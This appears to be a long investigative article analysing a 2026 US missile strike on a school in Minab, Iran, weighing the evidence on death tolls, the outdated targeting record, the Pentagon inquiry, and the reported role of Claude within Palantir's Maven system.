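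Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, had made a similar point before the interview in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*. He wrote that Amodei had accepted the use of his AI in targeting so long as humans stayed in the loop. Marcus argued that people who must approve many targets quickly will trust the software too much, making serious errors inevitable. He also praised Amodei for resisting the Pentagon, and wrote that if he had to choose between Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he would choose Amodei.

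Some critics misdescribed the limits. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked why, after Anthropic's principled stand, the US military had used Claude to attack Iran with "lethal autonomous weapons." It then listed simulating battles, assessing intelligence and identifying targets for air strikes, which are all decision support if a person approves the attack. If the weapons had been fully autonomous, the military would have crossed a red line and Amodei would have been wrong. Nong's criticism assumes that Amodei was right, which makes it harder to answer.

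### Selling AI for targeting at all

Prashad's deepest objection, which does not depend on these details, is that AI industry leaders no longer stand outside the machinery of war. He compared their promises of precision and fewer mistakes with twentieth-century claims that new technology would make war cleaner. In his view, the record gives little support to such claims, because technology often makes violence faster and larger even as its makers promise to restrain it.

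He accepted that Claude may have played a significant role in the strike, a minor one or none. His argument would therefore still hold if Claude were found to have had no role in Minab, but the strike would no longer be an example of what he is warning about.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics, reached a similar conclusion on technical grounds. In a paper presented in December 2025, she urged government agencies to ban generative AI from any part in controlling or guiding weapons because language models make too many mistakes. "You're going to kill noncombatants," she told the Associated Press on 3 March, speaking about military use in general, not the school. Anthropic cited the same unreliability when it refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Cummings and Anthropic disagree about whether a human check makes the errors tolerable.

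Others objected that the companies had abandoned their bans on military applications. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had such bans and gradually lifted them between 2024 and 2026. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the companies used to promise not to make AI for killing people and that "one after the other, they dropped this stuff." He had some sympathy for staff who feel trapped in a race with competitors, and he argued that only binding rules for every company would work.

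Zach Vorhies, whom the Russian state-funded outlet RT described as a Google whistleblower and Palantir insider, called the industry's case a "catch-22", because companies can respond to a mistake like Minab by asking for more data and promising that better information will prevent the next one. His comments appear in Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a copy of RT's article. He has a point about the incentive, but the promise could still be true, since accurate data about the building would presumably have protected the school.

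Amodei's answer to all of these critics was the argument he gave Bloomberg, that democracies need the capability to defend themselves. Fortune reported that he had already made this argument to CBS News soon after Trump's ban. That interview was about the contract dispute, so he did not devise the argument as an excuse for Minab.

For the same reason, it does not resolve questions about Minab. Someone can believe both that the United States should have AI as good as China's and that it used AI carelessly in Iran. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, comes close to that position. He once directed Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that led to the Maven Smart System, and Manson and Chang count him among the supporters of AI warfare. In early June he told a workshop at Stanford that many of the necessary rules were missing, and that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human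 judgment.

Shanahan worried that ambitious officers would use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets," he said, "but are they the right targets?" Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned in the same article that human approval could become a rubber stamp. Prashad would reject Amodei's argument about democracies outright, but Shanahan accepts the need for military AI and worries about how people use it. Amodei's reply was that policy belongs to the military's decision makers, but Shanahan thinks the military lacks the necessary rules.

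### How headlines changed the claim

Many readers first saw the story as a headline, and the headlines differed on whether US forces had used Claude in the strike. Manson and Chang wrote that Amodei did not know "if" they had. Stan's (2026) headline for The Next Web, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, also used "if", but a reader could take it to mean that Claude might have carried out the attack. An Indian news site used "how" instead of "if" in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Says Company Unaware of How Claude Was Used*.

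The claim also appears in a public database of news about harm from AI, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which filed the story as *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*.

| Source | Headline | Text underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Manson and Chang | "Doesn't Know If Claude Used" | Amodei does not know what role any AI had |
| *Anthropic CEO Says Company Unaware of How Claude Was Used* | "Unaware of How Claude Was Used" | The military "may" have used the models |
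| Paul | "Claude use in strike" | Amodei addressed reports of such use |
| Iran Herald, from RT | "Use of AI for Iran school bombing" | Amodei: "We don't know exactly how these models were used" |
| IBTimes UK | "Strike Linked to AI Targeting" | No public evidence that Claude directly selected the target |
| OECD | "Implicated" | "Uncertainty about the exact use" |

RT went furthest, saying in both its headline and its first sentence that Amodei was judging "the use of AI" in the strike, as if he had accepted that AI was used. RT en Español's *Anthropic, sobre el uso de su IA en el ataque a escuela* (2026) referred specifically to Anthropic's own AI. The English article relied on reports that outdated data in Palantir's software had led to the strike and that the software includes Claude. Even if both claims are right, they don't establish that Claude processed the file on the school.

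IBTimes UK used the word "linked" in its headline, which could cover an allegation, but many readers would take it to mean an established connection. Its text was more careful and referred to "allegations" that AI may have helped to identify targets connected to the strike.

Amodei's phrasing invited some of the criticism. He said he didn't know exactly "how" the military had used the models, and he called what Chang had described a "use case." Both can sound like an admission that US forces had used Claude in the strike. Only his next remark, that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had, left open the possibility that Claude had none. Bloomberg's description of the clip, which Modern Ghana reproduced, was also imprecise. It mentioned reports that the military was using Claude in the war, "including during a strike" that destroyed a girls' school.

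The claim that the US military had used AI in the bombing of the school was circulating before the interview. The summary of CalMatters' 24 April opinion article, *Children are in the crosshairs of artificial intelligence. Who will we blame?* (2026), stated it as fact. Prashad later wrote that the United States had used AI in the strike, "as it turns out", but a few lines later wrote that the role of AI "remains unclear."

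Robert Wright, an essayist whom Marcus quoted at length, was more open about his reasoning. He thought it "fairly likely" that Claude had helped to select the school, because Maven had reportedly suggested hundreds of targets before the war and the missiles hit the school on the first day. He presented this as a guess based on timing. How good a guess it is depends on how the school came to be on a target list, which Wright did not know.

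Software wrote the OECD entry, and its page warns that it does not represent the organization's official views. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has contributed to actual harm, from hazards, in which it could. The entry acknowledges that Claude's role is uncertain but classifies the strike as an incident, on the grounds that the deaths were real and Claude was reportedly involved. It may remain in use longer than the other responses, because researchers who later count AI incidents from the database will include Minab.

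## What investigations of the strike have established

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab strike. Public information about it comes from journalists, human rights groups, a United Nations (UN) mission, and anonymous American officials. Most investigators worked from a distance. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, so investigators relied on satellite images, videos posted online, and the few residents willing to talk.

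### The morning of 28 February

The fullest press account is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), published in early July. Its reporters combined video and satellite images with interviews, including one with a Minab resident who relayed the stories of several families. They checked the resident's account against lists of the dead and chronologies compiled by rights groups.

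The school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for families with close ties to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, or to other state institutions. Some pupils were children of Guard officers who worked at the base next door. Others came from the town, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. When the news reached the school, the staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who told him their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

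Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, spent four and a half months working out the order of the strikes, partly with Sky News. Its researchers located videos on a map, took measurements from photographs and built a 3D model of the site. They concluded that the attack began at about 11:22 a.m., that nine strikes landed within a minute and a half, and that the school was the fourth building hit.

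Iranian news outlets began reporting the attack on the school at 1:47 p.m., and further strikes hit the area at about 2:30 p.m. Forensic Architecture argued that US forces could have corrected their mistake between those times. To do so, they would have had to notice a foreign news report, believe it and act on it within about 45 minutes. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the military needed time to verify the Iranian claims.

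Witnesses disagree about how many missiles hit the school. Two Red Crescent medics and a parent told Middle East Eye that the principal had moved surviving children to a prayer room and phoned their parents before a second missile struck. Minab's mayor said the school was hit three times, and the UN mission later concluded that it was hit twice.

The medics' sequence of events is hard to fit into ninety seconds. The witnesses may have confused the earlier calls about the closure with calls made after the first explosion, or Forensic Architecture's chronology may be incomplete.

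### Whose missiles they were

Satellite images gave the first strong evidence about the strike. Within days of the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that a health clinic and other buildings near the school had also been hit, and three independent experts confirmed the finding. Human Rights Watch identified five damaged sites, including the clinic, where munitions had pierced the roof before exploding.

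Reuters journalists counted at least seven separate explosions along a line of about 325 metres, in an investigation also published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A stray missile would not normally leave this pattern, which suggests that somebody aimed guided weapons at individual buildings.

On 8 March, Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a three-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Trevor Ball, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, located the scene near the school and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, according to Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165*. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026)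 reports that Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security at Middlebury College, also thought the missile looked like a Tomahawk but was more cautious because of the poor picture quality.

The video shows an American weapon, a Tomahawk, in the same attack. It does not show a missile hitting the school, because smoke was already rising from that part of the compound when the camera caught the Tomahawk. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Iranian state media also published photographs of Tomahawk parts. A provincial official said the authorities had seized the remains of the weapons for analysis. Journalists and rights groups had no access to the site, so those fragments are weaker evidence than the satellite images.

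President Trump instead blamed Iran on 7 March, calling its munitions inaccurate, and two days later suggested that Iran might also have Tomahawks. No US official offered evidence for this. An inaccurate missile also poorly explains why several buildings in a row were each hit separately.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, came closest to an official admission. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May he conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Together with the images, this makes American responsibility about as certain as it can be without the Pentagon's report.

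### How many people died

The death toll is less settled, though the detailed counts now differ by only one. Minab's prosecutor gave a final total of 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 people after months of searching public sources for names. Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency, had published an earlier breakdown.

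| Who counted, and when | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors in Minab, 28 February | At least 108 bodies | Not known |
| Iranian state media, first days of March | About 150, then 165 to 180 | Most of the dead |
| Mizan, 3 March | 150 | 120 (66 boys, 54 girls) |
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) |
| Airwars, by early July | 157 named, possibly up to 168 | 123 |

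The higher figures date from when rescuers were still recovering the dead. The explosions had left many body parts unrecognizable, and an early count can include the same person twice or a missing person who later turns up alive. Forensic teams worked at the site for about seven months. In July, Iranian officials announced that DNA tests had matched 62 fragments to 32 pupils.

One early figure, 168, lasted because it became a symbol. Iran's footballers wore it on pins when they arrived for the World Cup, and its negotiators called their team "Minab 168." Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also cited it as a reported number in March, in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026).

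The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts probably differ because of how each treated a few cases. In addition to the 156 dead, officials presumed dead three children whose remains were never found. Adding them to the prosecutor's count of 120 children gives Airwars' figure of 123. Airwars lists 34 adults to the prosecutor's 35, and it seems to have counted a pregnant staff member as one death instead of two.

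Both counts contradict the common description of the victims as schoolgirls. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys.

The mistake of describing the school or its victims as all girls dates from the day of the strike, when Iran's foreign minister called the building a primary school for girls. On 6 March a group of UN experts referred to reports of "at least 165 schoolgirls" killed, in a statement preserved in Equipo Nizkor's *UN experts strongly condemn deadly missile strike on girls' school in Iran* (2026). That figure exceeds the prosecutor's final count of all victims. The mistake also appeared in coverage of Amodei's interview, including the Inshorts headline about 120 girls. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) still called the school "all-girls."

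### Why US forces aimed at the building

The leading explanation is that an old intelligence record still listed the school as part of the Guard base. The building's history is the best-documented part of this explanation, because anyone with archived satellite images can check it.

In 2013 the building stood inside the walls of a compound belonging to the Guard's navy. By October 2016, a new wall separated it from the rest. Human Rights Watch found that the school then had three entrances of its own, none with a military checkpoint. Amnesty International found that the compound's four guard posts were also gone by 2016. Images from August 2017 show a football pitch, and by 2018 the walls were pink and blue to mark the girls' and boys' yards. Reuters found the school's website and years of other online material about it.

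The clinic was also walled off from the base, between 2022 and 2023, and was also hit on 28 February. An old outline of the compound would have included both the school and the clinic, so the damage fits the theory of an outdated record, even without confirmation from an official. It doesn't prove the theory, because the clinic also had more recent ties to the Guard, whose commander had opened it in January 2025.

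Accounts differ on how active the base was. Minab's mayor, who had an obvious reason to play down the military presence, said it had closed about 15 years earlier and that all military personnel had left. But the Associated Press reported that officers were still working there, and Forensic Architecture described it as a brigade headquarters whose work was probably administrative.

Everything known about the record comes from officials, nearly all unnamed. On 11 March, The New York Times reported the military inquiry's preliminary finding that Central Command had fired on coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to Crust News, the agency's database still listed the school as part of the compound.

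In July an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, around 2019. The discovery did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staff, and the people who prepared the target did not know about it. CNN reported the same month that users of military intelligence systems had ignored the systems' warnings that the information on the target was out of date. O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the causes that US officials gave the press.

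In the official's account to the Associated Press, the staff lacked a fact that someone else in the system had, while in CNN's account they had a reason to check and did not. Both can be true, because staff could know that a record was old without knowing that the building was now a school. But the failure in CNN's account is harder to excuse, since anyone who looked at the site again would probably have seen the painted walls and the football pitch.

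Bloomberg reported on 18 September that officials called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures." They said Trump had demanded an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. They also blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians, as well as over-reliance on AI, though the database would have been wrong no matter which program processed it, or if none did.

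Wes Bryant is one of the few insiders who have spoken under their own names. He was a branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. He told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that Hegseth's cuts had stopped the office's work to update it. His evidence about the list as a whole makes an error of this kind more likely, but it doesn't show what the list contained about Minab.

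Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." If the officials' accounts are right, the false assumption behind the Minab strike was at least nine years old.

### The UN mission's finding

In 2022, the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. In a report dated 14 September 2026, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians.

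The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. That strike killed 22 people, and Central Command denies responsibility for it. The mission counted at least 178 dead in the two attacks, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves at least 156 for Minab, in line with the prosecutor's total of 156.

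The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. They ruled out a stray missile and damage spreading from an attack on the base. This fits the outdated-record explanation, in which the missile hit the location people had chosen.

The mission found that US forces had acted recklessly, directing the strikes at the building while aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It did not conclude that they knew the building was full of children and attacked it for that reason. According to Crust News, the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence."

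"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The report is not legally binding, though prosecutors could use it later. The mission also had to judge the Americans' state of mind without their help. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. The finding that the school was visible is therefore firmer than the finding of recklessness, which depends on what particular officers knew and which warnings they saw.

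The Trump administration did not address the details of the findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department gave the findings no credibility, noting that the United States had left the council. But the mission's report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, including killings "on a massive scale in all provinces" during its crackdown on protesters, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

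### The Pentagon's inquiry and the pressure from Congress

According to Amnesty International USA, the White House confirmed on 10 March that investigations had begun and said the Pentagon would release a full report. Three days later, after the preliminary finding had leaked, Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In May, Cooper called the inquiry "complex" and promised to make the findings public. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had reached its final stages by 19 June.

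Trump's statements changed during these months. In March he blamed Iran. In mid-June he said "mistakes are made" and "nobody did that on purpose," which sounded like an admission. About a week later, he told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and that, with missiles "flying all over the place," it might never be settled whose fault it was. "I don't think it was us," he said. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right."

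In July, CNN reported that the military had put off the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. According to Crust News, which is openly hostile to the administration, the same CNN story reported that nobody had ordered the review at all. Crust News quotes an official who said that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and that nobody had carried out a detailed analysis.

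If that is right, the inquiry may do better at explaining who approved the strike than why the record was wrong. Central Command also has a conflict of interest, because it carried out the attack, commissioned the investigation and reviewed its findings.

The Pentagon moved faster after the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, accepting responsibility and describing the operation in less than a month.

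Members of Congress from both parties have complained about the delay. Six Democratic senators asked in March how and why the strike happened, and two of them, Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin, wrote again in July. Mike Rounds, a Republican who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September, Thomas Massie, a House Republican, filed an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that mentions the school.

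By late June, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a version of the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation. According to Amnesty International USA, the limit would also apply until he released two investigations of civilian harm in Yemen and unedited videos of US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The provision would take effect only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

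On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although investigators had nearly finished it months before. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an over-reliance on AI. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon still had not released its findings, and it does not appear to have done so by early December.

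## What is reported about Claude in the US targeting system

Officials accuse Central Command's staff of trusting the Maven Smart System too much. US forces used this Palantir platform, which included Claude as one component, to plan strikes on Iran. Most press reports describe the platform as a whole, so their claims about Maven may not apply to Claude.

### From raw data to a target list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, at first to help analysts get through huge amounts of video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The fullest public description of the platform that grew out of the project is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The guide draws partly on unpublished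 Palantir documents.

Maven combines information that used to be held in separate systems, such as satellite and drone pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

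Image-recognition programs search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen, and analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in one program. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Maven also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

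Fixed buildings usually enter the system by another route. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Each has an identifying number and an agency responsible for updating the entry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article of 11 March. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialists may add a building years before a war, and that nobody may review the entry again until someone considers a strike. The official said planners use Maven to generate target lists from the database and can reorder them by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction.

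Language models were added to Maven later, through a layer Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, one tool lets staff analyse documents they upload, and another provides assistants that draw on an organization's own data. Sean Batir is a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images. He said that language models can also find patterns across thousands of image-recognition results and help analysts develop courses of action.

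An unnamed official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. This is one person's estimate, and it does not measure accuracy.

### Central Command's figures

Central Command has emphasized how many targets it hit. Manson and Chang reported its count as 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day over the whole period. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what US forces could hit in a day before Maven.

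The figures count targets struck, and do not show how many Maven proposed or how many Claude had any part in. They also don't mean that officers approved a target every 86 seconds, because the Israeli military said American and Israeli staff had spent "thousands of hours" compiling target lists before the war. The Washington Post's sources said that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks and that older targets may not have received a fresh review. Time was probably shortest in those weeks, when staff were adding new sites and should also have been checking old ones.

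### Where reports place Claude

The broadest claims came in the first days of the war, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson quoted these words on 4 March. The quoted passage gives no source or explanation of what "target identification" involved.

The Washington Post's report of the same day relied on three people familiar with Maven. In the version The News International reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), they said Maven was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritize targets. Two of them said that Claude, paired with Maven, had come into daily use across most of the military. The Post also reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance,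 but it attributed those functions to the system, not to Claude alone.

Later reports described a smaller role for Claude. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026), citing US officials and people briefed on the military inquiry, wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which relied on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, described Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use. Semafor reported on 18 March that Claude scans and summarizes documents. In June, Manson and Chang also wrote of points of interest, without attributing the statement to anyone.

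The difference may be partly one of wording. If an analyst asked Claude to read 500 reports and list the places that deserve a closer look, one official could call this target identification, and another could say Claude had only found points of interest. The former official quoted by Reader Supported News said planners could use AI tools such as Claude to generate target lists from the database, which is closer to the first description. If that is right, Claude could affect which records a planner saw without creating any of them.

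### In the platform, in the war, and at the school

Claude was part of the Maven platform, and no one appears to dispute this. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March 2026 that its products "are integrated with Anthropic." Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning it depended on a single AI supplier. On the day the war began, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Claude as "deeply integrated" into Maven.

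The evidence that US forces used Claude in the Iran campaign is also good, though most of it comes from unnamed sources. Four major news organizations reported it, and at least some of the people they cited had direct knowledge of the system or the inquiry. Admiral Cooper said publicly on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name Claude.

Other apparent confirmations provide less evidence. Anthropic's lawsuit of 9 March said the Pentagon had reportedly attacked Iran with the "very same tools" it had just banned, but its lawyers were citing press reports. Many news articles also repeated the first two reports. The National (2026), for example, credited the Journal and the Post and received no reply from Anthropic or the Pentagon.

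No direct public evidence shows that Claude helped to select the school. None of the officials quoted in these reports says that Claude processed the record on the building. People who believe Claude was involved usually reason that Maven handled the target and that Claude was part of Maven. But Maven can search and sort records without a language model, and Defense One notes that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any such model. Claude may have been involved, and its daily use makes that more likely, but nobody outside the military and its suppliers can reliably estimate the probability.

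OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), another entry in the software-written incident database, combines all three claims. It states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error. The entry is dated 18 March, a week after the New York Times reported that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Its explanation for listing the event discusses Anthropic's contract dispute, which has no bearing on how the school became a target.

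### How the school may have reached the list

People may have chosen the school without any help from AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti 2026, Semafor) attributed this view to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance from intelligence files, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker 2026, The Guardian) argued that language models had nothing to do with the targeting.

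Later reporting makes it hard to believe that no AI was involved. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarized Bloomberg's September investigation, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to this reporting, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. This does not show that a language model was involved, so Baker could be right about Claude even if Albergotti's sources were wrong about AI in general.

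The evidence best fits the account that Maven passed on the outdated record. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, cited unnamed sources in reporting for Reuters on 11 March that old data may have led to the strike. The New York Times reported that the label was already wrong when it reached Central Command. Software that does not check a label will repeat any mistake in it. A summary by Claude would probably have repeated the mistake too, and might have looked more current than the record it was based on.

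In an early account, a person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. An old outline of a naval base would not by itself explain why a school was identified as a factory. If the first person was right, somebody or some program had also recorded a specific use for the building. Officials have since described only an outdated military label, so the first person may have been mistaken.

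Language models can also fabricate information. Torpey mentions a separate case in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst the false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Nothing published suggests that this happened at Minab, where the record had been out of date for years before the Pentagon had Claude.

Maven may also have moved the school up the list. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. A stationary, easily destroyed building could score well on some of the measures that planners can choose, and those scores don't measure who is inside. Maven recommended the site, but that does not prove that the software raised its priority. Commanders wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy early, and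 the ranking may only have applied their instructions.

The staff were already sending the children home when the missiles arrived, so a strike on the second day would probably have hit an almost empty building. Among the ways AI might have contributed, only a higher ranking could have changed the number of deaths even though the software did not make the mistake in the record.

The last possibility is that the software failed to flag a conflict between the military record and public information. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Defense One reports that Maven combines open and classified sources, but no public account establishes whether it could search the school's website or Google Maps. It could not have found the conflict without access to at least one of them, and if it had access, investigators would still need to know whether anyone had set it up to look for such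 conflicts.

Some software seems to have warned users that the intelligence was old. Two sources told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated. If CNN's sources are right, people were mainly responsible for the failure at that stage.

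Several of these things could have happened together. Maven could have accepted the old record, ranked it highly and shown no sign of a conflict, with or without Claude. Different records and witnesses would be needed to confirm each one:

| Possible account | Records that would confirm it | People who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI role | Approval files and Maven's access logs showing that staff chose and ranked the site without its AI tools | The analysts who proposed the target and the officer who approved it |
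| AI passed on an outdated record | The agency's original entry and Maven's output, with the same wrong label; any summary by Claude that repeated it | The staff who imported the record or asked for a summary |
| AI raised the site's priority | The site's rank before and after each program processed it, with the settings in use | The planners who set the ranking criteria |
| AI failed to flag a conflict | A list of the data sources Maven could search, the checks it ran and the warnings it displayed | Users who expected a warning and the engineers who knew which checks existed |

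To establish Claude's role, investigators would need the questions staff entered, Claude's replies and evidence that somebody used those replies. The identifying number in the target database should make these records easier to find, if the system kept them. It is unclear whether it did, because the military told Airwars that it cannot tell which strikes relied on machine learning. Anthropic could not supply any missing records because it cannot see military users' requests.

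More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March asking what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. As of September the Pentagon had not answered publicly, and it refused to confirm or deny any AI role when Futurism asked. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). A full answer to his question would help to show whether the error began with people, but investigators would still need the software's logs to determine what it contributed afterwards.

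### Palantir's denial and the charge of over-reliance

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Torpey. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven.

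The officials who blamed over-reliance on AI told Bloomberg that some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag out-of-date records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. In Torpey's account, the officials criticized the AI in Maven generally and did not single out Claude.

It also conflicts less with what officials told the New York Times in March than it seems to. A person can make an error that new technology did not cause, and others can miss it because they trust the technology to catch it.

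Palantir's denial can be true in the same way, because software can work as designed while its users believe it does something else. It therefore matters what Palantir and the Pentagon told the users. If the training materials explained that Maven did not check old intelligence, the users had little excuse. If the screen recommended a target without showing how old the record was, Palantir would share the blame for a misleading design, even though the data came from the government.

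Both sides have interests to protect. Palantir's Maven contract has a ceiling of more than $1 billion, and military officials can reduce their own share of the blame by pointing to a supplier. The two sides also have close ties, since Palantir employs several former senior officers, some of whom hold high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes suggest that Maven had no adequate check of this kind in February, but they don't establish that Palantir had promised one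 or that it would have caught this error. Tests of AI models on images of the site can help show whether such a check could have worked, but not whether anyone ran one.

### Claude's own answers about the strike

Shane Harris, a journalist at The Atlantic, told an audience in Amsterdam that he had asked Claude how it felt about the US military using it to select targets. In the reply, as The New Republic quoted it, Claude called this "genuinely troubling," described itself as part of a system that produced coordinates for air strikes, and linked those strikes to the killing of over 170 children at a Tehran school. Some commenters on the video were moved by what they took for remorse.

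The reply is not evidence of what Claude did. A language model does not remember what other customers have asked it, and the public version of Claude has no access to military records. The Pentagon used separate models, Claude Gov, on classified networks. The answer to Harris could therefore draw only on public text and on his question, which already assumed that the military used Claude to select targets. Language models often answer as if such assumptions were true. If he had asked whether the press had exaggerated Claude's role, he might have received a denial, which would not have been evidence either.

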